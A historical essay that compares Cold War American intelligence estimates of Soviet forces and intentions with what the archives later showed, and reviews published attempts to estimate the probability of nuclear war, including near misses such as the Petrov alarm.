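A government decides which weapons it needs partly by judging what its rival has and wants. For most of the Cold War, American officials made those judgements with very little evidence. Historians have since been able to check many of the judgements, using satellite photographs and, later, the archives that opened around the time the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

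### Bombers and missiles

From 1955 to 1957 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to build 700 to 800 heavy bombers. It never had more than about 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers, according to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. CIA analysts had corrected the error by 1958, with the help of U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet aircraft factories. By then Sputnik had set off a greater alarm about a "missile gap". In December 1957 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four by that date.

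The first Soviet intercontinental missile was too bulky to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders decided to wait for a better one. Khrushchev hid this by boasting in 1959 that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. Foreigners could hardly travel in the Soviet Union, so the American armed services had to guess how many there were. Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that in 1960 the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Air Force, whose budget depended most on the answer, expected about 200. When the Soviet Union paused its missile tests for a long period in 1958–59, the Army, the Navy and the CIA suspected technical trouble, but the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that the Russians were already deploying it.

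Analysts also leaned towards high estimates because they thought an underestimate might lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the country to spend more on defence than it needed to. Garthoff objects that they treated the Soviet threat as fixed, when Soviet leaders were partly reacting to what the United States built.

New evidence, above all from satellites, ended the alarm in September 1961. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified intelligence estimate, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 intercontinental launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The same document put the number of launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of NATO countries in Europe. West Germans and Britons therefore had good reason to be afraid, although Americans had been frightened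 of missiles that did not exist.

The agencies began to underestimate the Soviet missile force after years of greatly overestimating it. In March 1963 they saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). They reasoned that a few hundred well-protected missiles would be enough to deter an attack. That was true, but the United States was building a thousand with the same aim, so the Soviet Union would not necessarily stop at a few hundred.

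| | American forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers (forecasts of 1955–57) | 700–800 | About 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 (forecast of 1957) | Up to 500 | 4 |
| Intercontinental missiles in mid-1970 (forecast of 1964) | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| Backfire bombers in 1984 (forecast of 1976) | 500 | 235 |

American intelligence also missed some dangers. The first Soviet atomic test came years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, and Western governments did not learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1989. In September 1962 the agencies agreed unanimously that the Soviet Union would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba, when the missiles were already on their way. Halving every official estimate would have been more accurate about the bombers, but it would not have left anyone better prepared for these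 dangers.

### Team B

As the Soviet missile force outgrew the low estimates of the 1960s, critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, complained that the CIA was complacent. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, who then ran the agency, let a group of outsiders examine the same secret evidence as its own analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the group, known as Team B, and Paul Nitze was a member.

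Team B concluded in its report that within ten years Soviet leaders might well expect enough military superiority for "a dramatically more aggressive pursuit of their hegemonic objectives", including direct challenges to vital Western interests. It saw no sign that the needs of the civilian economy were holding back Soviet strategic forces. In fact Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. They did not speed it up again for nine years, and ten years after the report Gorbachev was offering to disarm.

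Garthoff finds that nearly all of Team B's specific criticisms were wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger. When the group found no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, it treated the lack of evidence as ominous, so it would have been alarmed whether or not it found any.

Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing bad habits among analysts, such as studying each Soviet weapon in isolation. The CIA's draft memorandum *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (February 1977) also accepted that intelligence agencies made too little effort to understand the motives behind Soviet military policy, but called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the exercise without deciding whose estimates were right. It thought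 Team B had made some valid criticisms, but that its organisers had chosen members from only one part of the range of opinion. Team B was right that the CIA tended to assume Soviet leaders thought like Americans, but its own assumption about how they thought turned out to be worse.

The most influential fear of these years was that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of America's land-based missiles in their silos. Whether they could do so depended on their accuracy. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Pavel Podvig, 2008) checks the American figures against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half of a missile's warheads land. For the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s, American intelligence put that radius at 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners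 put it at 350 to 400 metres, based on their own flight tests.

A difference of about 120 metres in accuracy greatly changes a hardened silo's chance of survival. In the standard formula, a silo's chance of surviving one warhead is ½ raised to the power (R/C)², where R is the distance at which the warhead destroys the silo and C is the accuracy radius. Suppose two warheads with an accuracy radius of 250 metres would leave 10% of silos intact. With a radius of 375 metres, the exponent is multiplied by (250/375)², or 0.44, so the surviving share rises to 0.10^0.44, or about 36%. Of 1,000 American missiles, about 360 would survive instead of 100, even if every Soviet missile worked perfectly. American submarines and bombers could also have retaliated.

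Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. He finds that Soviet engineers worked much harder on making missiles survive an attack than on making them accurate, and that they shelved a guided warhead that would have been useful for a first strike. He attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of a military industry that nobody in Moscow could control. Much of this evidence comes from one official's papers, but the papers record internal test results, which Soviet engineers had no reason to falsify for foreign readers.

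### The Soviet economy

Americans also overestimated the economy that paid for these weapons. In the 1961 edition of his best-selling textbook, the economist Paul Samuelson suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. The CIA reported in the 1970s that Soviet growth was slowing, but it still put Soviet output at roughly half the American level in the 1980s. Some later estimates are nearer a third.

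In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the military's share of the Soviet economy from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent, because it had found that the Soviet Union was paying about twice as much for its known weapons as analysts had thought. Some people took the new estimate as proof of a huge build-up, but the CIA had not found any new tanks or missiles. The same forces were a heavier burden on a weaker economy than analysts had assumed. The Soviet Union was therefore no less dangerous in a war, but it was less able to keep up the competition for decades.

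### What Soviet leaders wanted

In December 1950, after China entered the Korean War, American intelligence agencies warned that the Soviet Union might already have decided on a general war. Historians have found no such decision in the archives.

The records show that Stalin took risks through other people and tried to avoid fighting the United States directly. In September 1949, a month after the Soviet atomic test, his Politburo told the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung not to attack the South. Stalin changed his mind the following January. Holloway thinks the Communist victory in China influenced him more than the bomb did, because by the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had made only enough plutonium for two more bombs. When the war went badly for the North, Stalin pressed Mao to send Chinese troops and assured him that the United States was not ready for a "big war". In the same message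 he wrote that if war was inevitable, it was better to fight it now than in a few years. He may have written this only to persuade Mao, but a leader who would never accept a world war would not have written it.

The Soviet army's plans were much bolder than Stalin's diplomacy. In 1950 its planners expected to answer American atomic bombing by driving the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East. A 1964 plan for the Czechoslovak army, which the historian Petr Luňák found in Prague, has troops crossing southern Germany into France and approaching Lyon in little more than a week, after nuclear strikes by both sides. A Polish map from a 1979 exercise shows Soviet-bloc armies reaching the Rhine in seven days. Both documents assume that NATO has attacked first, which is weak evidence of peaceful intentions because a staff officer would probably open any plan that way. The plans are also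 weak evidence of a decision to invade, since armies prepare for wars that their governments hope to avoid.

Soviet leaders did use force several times to keep Communist governments in power:

- In Hungary in 1956, notes of the leadership's meetings show that it agreed on 30 October to withdraw its troops and negotiate, then reversed itself the next day. Khrushchev feared that leaving would look like weakness. The fighting killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and some 200,000 fled.
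- In August 1968, Soviet-led armies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its Communist leaders from relaxing censorship and party control. More than a hundred civilians died.
- In March 1979 the Politburo refused to send combat troops to save Afghanistan's Communist government from a revolt. It sent them in December, after Hafizullah Amin had murdered the president and Soviet leaders had begun to suspect Amin of turning to the Americans. Many people in Washington feared a drive towards the oil of the Persian Gulf, but the published records show no such plan. The war killed perhaps a million Afghans, and more than five million left the country.

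Two years later, however, the Soviet leadership decided not to send troops into Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity had gained about ten million members. On 10 December 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the Politburo that the Soviet Union should not send in troops even if Solidarity took control. Three days later the Polish government imposed martial law itself.

Historians still disagree about what drove Soviet expansion. In *Stalin and the Fate of Europe* (2019), Norman Naimark argues that Stalin had no fixed plan for the continent and adjusted his aims to the resistance he met in each country. John Lewis Gaddis gave more weight to ideology and Stalin's personality in *We Now Know* (1997), and concluded that a cold war was unavoidable as long as Stalin was in charge. Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov combined the two views in *Inside the Kremlin's Cold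 War* (1996), arguing that Soviet leaders pursued security as the tsars had and also believed they were leading a world revolution.

An opportunist and a believer could both have taken over a weakly defended country, but they would have differed in when they stopped. Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade when it failed, and Khrushchev dropped his deadlines over Berlin, so the evidence favours Naimark on this point. It also counts against the advocates of preventive war, who thought that a Soviet Union with atomic bombs would sooner or later start a world war. But it doesn't show that Erich Fromm was right to expect restraint towards a disarmed West. Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, recalled that each side put pressure on the other, but "of course you have to know the limits". American forces set many of those limits, and we cannot tell from the archives how Soviet leaders would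 have behaved without them.

### What Soviet rule was like

People who feared Soviet domination in the late 1940s were thinking of Stalin's rule, and the archives have confirmed how murderous it was. The famine that followed his seizure of peasants' land and grain killed at least five million people in the early 1930s, including nearly four million in Ukraine. In 1937 and 1938 the secret police shot more than 680,000 people. At least 1.5 million prisoners died in the camps and penal colonies between 1930 and 1953.

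Stalin's annexations give the best idea of what a Soviet conquest of Western Europe might have been like at first. After the Soviet Union took eastern Poland in 1939, it deported more than 300,000 people and shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them army officers, policemen and professionals. In March 1949 Soviet forces deported about 90,000 people from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within a few days, most of them women, children and the elderly.

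Terror on that scale ended with Stalin. At his death in March 1953, about 2.5 million people were in camps and colonies, and more than 2.5 million others were living in forced exile. His successors announced an amnesty within weeks and released over a million prisoners. By 1960 the camps and colonies held fewer than 600,000 people, nearly all for ordinary crimes, and the number of political prisoners had fallen from around half a million to about ten thousand. Soviet leaders also stopped killing each other. They executed Beria in 1953, but they let Khrushchev retire on a pension after removing him in 1964.

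The Soviet Union remained a dictatorship whose citizens could not choose their government or freely leave the country. Soldiers shot dead more than twenty people after a strike in Novocherkassk in 1962, and doctors later confined dissidents in psychiatric hospitals. But someone who criticised the government in 1975 risked losing their job or spending years in prison, while in 1937 they would have risked being shot along with friends and colleagues.

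Life also varied widely between the countries within Moscow's reach. In Stalinist Poland, the government imprisoned the head of the Catholic Church, hunted down former resistance fighters and forced farmers into collectives. After 1956 most of the collectives broke up, and the Church became a centre of opposition. Finland, which was never a Soviet satellite, signed a treaty with Moscow in 1948 but kept its elections, private businesses and independent courts. In return, Finnish newspapers avoided offending the Soviet Union, and politicians whom Moscow disliked had trouble reaching office.

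Finland was under Soviet influence but not Soviet domination, and some people in the West thought disarmament would lead to nothing worse than a similar arrangement. But Finnish forces had killed more than 100,000 Soviet soldiers in the winter of 1939–40, so Stalin knew that an occupation might bring heavy losses. Finland was also a small country next to neutral Sweden. Stalin might have treated West Germany, which was far richer and had recently invaded the Soviet Union, much more like Poland.

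### The end of one Communist bloc

Early Cold War planners often assumed that any country that became Communist would strengthen Moscow. Yugoslavia disproved this in 1948, when its Communist leader, Tito, refused to take Stalin's orders and survived. The break with China was far more important. Mao objected to Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin in 1956 and to his talk of coexistence with the West. In 1960 Khrushchev withdrew more than a thousand Soviet experts from China, and the two parties were soon attacking each other in public.

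After the border fighting of 1969, the Soviet Union increased its forces facing China from 15 divisions to more than 50 by the early 1980s. Those troops could not threaten Western Europe at the same time. The split between the Soviet Union and China also removed any realistic prospect of a single Communist power ruling Eurasia, the outcome Nitze had feared in 1950 and the one that would have been hardest to resist or outlast. Independence from Moscow did not make Communist rule milder. Mao was no longer under Soviet influence when his policies caused most of the deaths in the famine of 1959–61, which killed around 30 million people.

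### Who foresaw the change?

Among the early writers, George Kennan came closest to predicting what happened. In "The Sources of Soviet Conduct", published in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1947, he argued that the Soviet system carried the seeds of its own decay. He pointed to an exhausted population, an uneven economy and a party with no reliable way of passing power from one leader to the next. If the West firmly contained Soviet expansion, he expected the strain to lead to "either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". He thought containment might need to last ten to fifteen years. It lasted more than forty, and the Soviet Union mellowed before it broke up.

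In *A Historic Opportunity*, a January 1959 article in *The New Leader*, the University of California philosopher Lewis Feuer wrote that outsiders could do more than contain the Soviet Union. He complained that experts on the country had a "necessitarian bias". They treated it as a closed system that developed by its own laws, so nothing the West did could change it. Feuer thought that countries, like people, are partly shaped by how others treat them. He argued that the United States had begun to desegregate its schools largely because it wanted the good opinion of non-Communist countries.

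Feuer gave three examples of chances he thought the West had missed. In February 1918 the Bolshevik leadership voted six to five to seek Allied help against Germany, but the Allies offered none. In 1919 the Allies passed up a proposed settlement with Lenin's government and tied food relief to military conditions. In the 1930s the West rejected a Soviet offer of an alliance against Hitler. Feuer thought another chance had come, because scientists were debating freely again and other writers could defend Boris Pasternak when the party attacked him.

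Feuer's examples are hard to test, and the first is doubtful. Lenin shut down Russia's elected assembly in January 1918, before the Allies could have reassured or frightened him. But Feuer was right that the system could change and that its leaders sometimes faced real choices. Many specialists doubted both for another thirty years.

Jeane Kirkpatrick made the best-known case against expecting Communist governments to change. In "Dictatorships and Double Standards", published in *Commentary* in November 1979, she compared them with traditional autocracies such as the Shah's Iran. She argued that traditional rulers leave existing religion, family life and habits mostly alone, and that their countries sometimes become democracies. Communist governments, in her view, try to control the whole of society, and history gave "no grounds for expecting that radical totalitarian regimes will transform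 themselves". The article impressed Ronald Reagan, who made her his ambassador to the United Nations.

Kirkpatrick was right about the past, since no Communist government had peacefully given up power when she wrote this. Ten years later, six Communist governments lost power within months. In June 1989 Solidarity won nearly every seat it was allowed to contest in a Polish election, and in August Poland got a non-Communist prime minister. The Berlin Wall opened in November. Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks, and Romania was the only one of the six countries where many people died, more than a thousand. Inside the Soviet Union, soldiers killed fourteen people in Lithuania in January 1991, and in August hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed. By the end of the year the country had become fifteen independent states.

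Kirkpatrick was wrong to infer a general law from a short record. When she wrote, the oldest Communist government had been in power for 62 years, and most had been in power for thirty-odd years. Her argument holds up better in other cases. Communist parties still govern China, Vietnam and Cuba, and several of the autocracies she thought reformable, including South Korea and Taiwan, did become democracies.

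A few people predicted the collapse more precisely. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a 1970 book whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He expected a war with China to break it up along national lines. In 1976 the French demographer Emmanuel Todd took rising infant mortality as a sign that the system was failing. But people made so many predictions about the Soviet Union that some were bound to come true, and a policymaker in 1976 had no good way to know that Todd was a better guide than Team B.

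### Did the threat fade because the West resisted?

A defender of Western policy can object that none of this shows the fears were exaggerated. The Soviet Union may have stayed cautious, softened and collapsed because the West opposed it. Kennan's prediction that it would mellow depended on the West preventing it from expanding.

Western resistance probably did limit Soviet expansion. Stalin gave up the Berlin blockade because the airlift had defeated it, and he agreed to the invasion of South Korea when American troops had left and Washington had not clearly promised to defend it. It is much harder to credit resistance with the fall in terror after 1953. Stalin's successors had lived in fear of him and did not want another Stalin, and the camps were losing money and facing revolts. No Western threat or promise made the new leaders release prisoners. China's break with Moscow grew mainly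 out of quarrels between the two Communist parties, although American pressure over Taiwan made those quarrels worse by showing how little risk Khrushchev would take for Mao.

Some of Reagan's supporters credit his military build-up with the Soviet collapse. Peter Schweizer argued in *Victory* (1994) that the arms race, aid to Afghan rebels and economic pressure together broke the Soviet Union. The war in Afghanistan did hurt it. But by Garthoff's account, Soviet leaders kept the growth of military spending low from about 1976 until the mid-1980s, so they did not respond to Reagan's early build-up with ruinous spending. Kennan wrote in 1992 that hardline American policies had delayed change in the Soviet Union by strengthening hardliners in Moscow.

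West European freedom and prosperity had a clearer effect. By 1961 about three million people had left East Germany for the West, and in 1989 thousands more escaped through Hungary as soon as its government opened the border. Poland and Hungary owed large debts to Western banks and governments. Gorbachev and his advisers could see how far their economy had fallen behind Western ones. If the Soviet Union had dominated Western Europe since 1950, East Germans would have had nowhere to go, and Gorbachev would have had no prosperous neighbours to compare the Soviet economy with.

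## How likely was nuclear war?

Historians cannot check estimates of the chance of nuclear war as they could check American forecasts of Soviet missiles, which they compared with the number built once the archives opened. A war that did not happen may have been nearly impossible or one bad decision away. People have estimated the chance anyway, some from their own memories of the Cuban crisis and others from records of crises and false alarms. Their results differ enormously, partly because they were estimating different things.

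### What the participants thought in 1962

Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, wrote in 1965 that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to the president "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, who had attended the same meetings, estimated in a 1988 book that the risk of nuclear war had been no more than one in a hundred.

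Scouras (2021) points out in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory study, that Kennedy gave odds of war, while Bundy gave odds of nuclear war. Scouras thinks a conventional war, over Berlin for example, would very likely have turned nuclear. If the chance of that was two in three, Kennedy's odds imply a 22% to 33% chance of nuclear war, which is still more than twenty times Bundy's figure.

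The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman (2020) shows in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* that other participants disagreed just as widely. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, recalled that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange", while McNamara remembered thinking he might not live out the week.

All of these are recollections. Sorensen was reporting what Kennedy said afterwards, and Bundy was writing twenty-six years later, when it was easy to see the outcome as the likely one. Kennedy's advisers also did not know at the time that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. On 28 October, after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw his missiles, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still described air attack followed by invasion as the best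 course in the long run. Scouras doubts we can say how knowing about these weapons would have changed Kennedy's or Bundy's figure, since both men may have allowed for unpleasant surprises. Hellman (2022), in *CMC at 60*, takes the new evidence into account and puts the chance that such a crisis would become a full-scale nuclear war above 10%.

The disagreement about this one crisis greatly affects any estimate of the risk for the whole Cold War. If Cuba was the only serious danger in the 42 years between the first Soviet bomb and the Soviet collapse, a 30% risk in 1962 averages about 0.8% a year over that period, and a 1% risk averages about 0.02%.

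### Estimates for a year and for the whole Cold War

In 2008 Hellman tried to calculate the annual risk from a single cause, a crisis like Cuba that got out of control. He counted three events in fifty years that might have started such a crisis, or 6% a year, and assumed that one in three would do so. He then put the chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this would lead to full-scale war at 10% to 50% as well. The annual risk is the product of the four numbers:

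- Lowest: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02%
- Highest: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%

The first two numbers together imply one Cuban crisis every fifty years, which is roughly what happened. The others are judgements. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), Hellman based his range on the history of the Cuban crisis and on what its participants had said, so his result reflects their disagreement. He considers the result a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war.

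By 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler argument. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of getting through sixty years without a nuclear war would be less than one in 500, so 10% is almost certainly too high. A risk of 0.1% would mean the world could carry on as it was for about a thousand years before a full-scale war, which he thinks is too optimistic. That leaves a risk of about 1% a year, or between 0.3% and 3%. The argument against 10% is strong because it uses the historical record, but the argument against 0.1% relies on an intuition that someone who thinks governments are careful with nuclear weapons can reject.

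Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied another route to nuclear war, in which one country launches its missiles because it wrongly believes the other has already attacked. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to a launch. In the American system, duty officers hold a conference to examine a warning from one sensor. If a second kind of sensor appears to confirm the attack, they hold a more serious conference, and if they still believe the warning, they bring in the president. From 1977 to 1983, false signals led to 999 conferences of the first kind and six of the second, but none that involved the president.

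Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual risk of such a war between the United States and Russia at 2% on average, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. The average falls to 1% if leaders would believe a warning only during a crisis. They assumed that the warning systems had worked much the same way since about 1975, so their figures are of little use for the 1950s, when most nuclear weapons would have arrived by bomber and leaders would have had hours to decide.

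The chance that a leader would launch after such a warning was the hardest number to find. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case, in 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile and President Boris Yeltsin did not retaliate. For failures that had never occurred, they began by treating every probability from zero to 100% as equally likely. After one case of restraint, that method still gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader would launch. They accept that their methods probably overstate some probabilities, though they also left out other ways a war could start.

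Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated the risk of nuclear war over the whole Cold War, which he took to have lasted 44 years. He used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising an initial probability in light of evidence. For the Cuban crisis, he started with about 21%, the midpoint between Kennedy's estimate and Bundy's, and lowered it because no war had followed. After adding the other crises and a long list of accidents and false alarms, he estimated a 44% chance of nuclear war, or about 1.3% a year. His second estimate, 61%, also includes the chance that a large conventional war would have broken out and turned nuclear, and allows for the possibility of more crises and alarms than actually occurred.

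Both of Lundgren's figures depend heavily on his inputs. Halving or doubling the seven assumptions behind the 44% moves it anywhere from 7% to 91%. The most important incident occurred in September 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed a warning of American missiles. Lundgren counts this as the only case in which a country mistook a mishap for an attack. Without it, his estimate of the risk from mishaps falls from 35% to 15%, which would lower the combined figure to about 27%. But Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, so it is questionable whether the incident qualifies.

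Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett attempted a more complete model in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018). They set out fourteen ways a nuclear war could begin and listed sixty historical incidents, including the Second World War. They gave no probability because that would have meant judging how close each incident came to war, which experts disagree about.

| Author | Method | What the estimate covers | Result |
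|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, according to Sorensen | Personal judgement | War of any kind in the 1962 crisis | 33–50% |
| Bundy | Personal judgement | Nuclear war in the 1962 crisis | Up to 1% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Multiplying the chances of four steps | Full-scale war from a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% a year |
| Hellman, 2020 | Ruling out figures that seem too high or too low | Full-scale war from any cause | 0.3–3% a year |
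| Barrett and colleagues | Fault tree and false-alarm records | War by mistake, with warning systems in use since about 1975 | 2% a year on average (0.02–7%) |
| Lundgren | Bayes's theorem | Nuclear war from crises and mishaps over 44 years | 44% |
| Lundgren | Bayes's theorem | The same, with conventional war added and allowing for more or fewer incidents | 61% |
| Baum and colleagues | Fourteen scenarios and sixty incidents | All routes to nuclear war since 1945 | No estimate |

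Several of the annual estimates are close to 1%, but their agreement is weaker support for that figure than it seems. Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman, and both Hellman and Lundgren relied on what Kennedy's circle said about the Cuban Missile Crisis. Scouras also notes that intuitive estimates of nuclear risk tend to be either 1% or 50%, which suggests that people cannot judge such risks very precisely.

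Asking more experts has not helped much. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 of them how likely a nuclear attack was anywhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100% and averaged 29%. Most were thinking of terrorists, and no attack occurred. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated a person's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was one in 5,000 and the lowest one in 20 billion.

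The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports a test of whether more detailed questions would reduce disagreement among experts. At three workshops in 2024, 36 people estimated how likely an imaginary crisis in 2029 was to pass each of several stages on the way to a nuclear attack on an American state, and their estimates still differed enormously. The discussions suggested that the disagreement came less from the forecasting method than from participants' different ideas about how wars escalate and whether anyone could stop a nuclear war once it had begun.

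### Four near misses

Since no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, much of the evidence comes from near misses, incidents that could have led to nuclear use but did not.

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface near the quarantine line around Cuba. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one member of the crew, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have started and ordered his men to ready the torpedo, but others talked him out of using it. In the best-known version, which Scouras repeats, firing required the consent of three officers, and Vasili Arkhipov persuaded Savitsky to surface instead. Baum and colleagues cite other accounts in which Arkhipov calmed the captain down but the submarine never came close to firing. The submarine, the torpedo and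 the depth charges are well documented, but our knowledge of what Savitsky said and meant depends on memories that became public forty years later.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Some fighter aircraft took off, but satellites and radars showed no missiles, and officers recognised the mistake within minutes. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose research Lundgren cites, found that engineers had been testing new software and that their simulated attack had somehow passed into the live warning system. Newspapers had reported that someone loaded a training tape into the live system, but Sagan found no misplaced tape.

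Petrov's alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. He was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a satellite system reported five American missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no proof. He later explained that the system was new, that nobody would start a war with five missiles, and that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". Sunlight had triggered the satellite's sensors. If Petrov had reported an attack, war might still not have followed, because the decision belonged to people well above him and Soviet radars would have shown no missiles. Weiner's claim in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* that another officer would probably have started a nuclear war by reporting an attack therefore goes too far.

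Six weeks later, NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise in which officers practised asking for permission to use nuclear weapons and sending the orders. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and during the exercise the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" without realising it. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was coming. The alert shows that Soviet commanders took precautions, but not that anyone in Moscow considered striking first.

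### Why survival settles little

The simplest argument for a low risk is that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. If the annual risk is a constant r, the chance of 42 years without a war is (1 − r) multiplied by itself 42 times:

| Annual risk | Chance of 42 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 4% |
| 0.3% | 88% | 12% |
| 1% | 66% | 34% |
| 3% | 28% | 72% |
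| 10% | 1% | 99% |

Forty-two years of peace were therefore likely whether the risk of nuclear war was 0.1% a year (a 96% chance of peace) or 1% a year (66%). This evidence favours the lower figure by about 1.5 to 1, so someone who thought the two equally plausible in 1949 should have ended the Cold War about 59% confident in the lower one. It would take around 330 years of peace to favour 0.1% over 1% by twenty to one. The record does count heavily against the highest estimates, since 42 years of peace favour 1% over 10% by more than fifty to one.

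Hellman compares each year without nuclear war to a coin landing tails. A long run of tails shows that heads cannot be very common, but not whether they are rare or extremely rare. To learn more, he looks for tosses that nearly came up heads. Treating the risk as constant is a simplification, because the danger was far greater in October 1962 than in most other months, and a few bad weeks might account for most of the total risk.

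The risk of a war that would have killed everyone is even harder to judge. An extinction leaves nobody to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, however great the danger was. This is an extreme form of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a risk only by the cases that came through it. Some argue that survival is therefore no evidence about the risk of extinction. The philosopher John Leslie disagreed, and imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

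This difficulty is smaller for the Cold War, because a nuclear war would probably have left many people alive to know about it. Suppose such a war would have killed half of humanity. With a 1% annual risk, 100 Cold Wars would produce about 66 peaceful worlds and 34 worlds with half as many people, so 79% of the people alive afterwards would be in peaceful worlds. With a 0.1% risk, the share would be 98%. If we reason as though we might have been any of these people, the peace we observed is evidence for the lower risk by only about 1.2 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 when we count worlds. If war killed everyone, the ratio would be exactly 1 to 1. Leslie would reject this way of counting, but even on his view, the 1.5 to 1 ratio does little to show which risk is correct.

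### Safeguards or luck?

Sceptics conclude from the same near misses that the danger was small. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war. John Mueller, an American political scientist, has long argued that leaders who remembered two world wars took care to avoid a third. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to destroy any anti-aircraft site that shot down an American U-2 spy plane. When a site shot one down on 27 October, killing the pilot, Kennedy held back. Castro urged Khrushchev to strike the United States first if it invaded Cuba, but Khrushchev refused.

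The American warning records also support the sceptics' view, since officers dismissed nearly all the false signals at the first stage and the other six at the second. A list of these alarms cannot show how close war came, because somebody noticed the mistake each time.

But six cases are too few to show that the second stage was reliable. Even if one in three serious false alarms would normally have reached the president, there was about a 9% chance that none of the six would. The checks were also weakest when the risk was greatest. Barrett and colleagues describe how American officers counted political tension as evidence, alongside satellite and radar data. In calm times they wanted two kinds of sensor to agree, but in a crisis one might have been enough. The checks' failures were therefore not independent, so the small chances of each failing should not simply be multiplied together.

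Sagan made a broader version of this argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He thought that organisations as complicated as nuclear forces will have accidents nobody foresaw, and that extra safeguards can create new ones. One of his examples also comes from 27 October 1962, when another U-2 got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it, but the two groups never met. Because of the crisis, the American planes carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and only the pilots' discipline prevented them from firing.

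Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist in Paris, concludes more broadly that people have mistaken luck for control. Weiner uses this argument against the common belief that deterrence "fails safe" because calm people or technical safeguards will always prevent disaster. "Luck" means that the outcome depended on something nobody had arranged for the purpose, such as which officer was on duty. Petrov's presence was lucky if another officer in his place would have reported an attack, but the world was lucky to avoid a war only if the later checks would have failed too.

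Secrecy has also left the record of close calls incomplete and biased, according to Bennett, a political scientist who contributed to Scouras's study. Governments have reasons to hide failures, and the Soviet government hid more than the American one. Journalists and campaigners have reasons to exaggerate the known incidents. Finding more cases would not settle the argument unless historians could also learn what the people involved would have done next.

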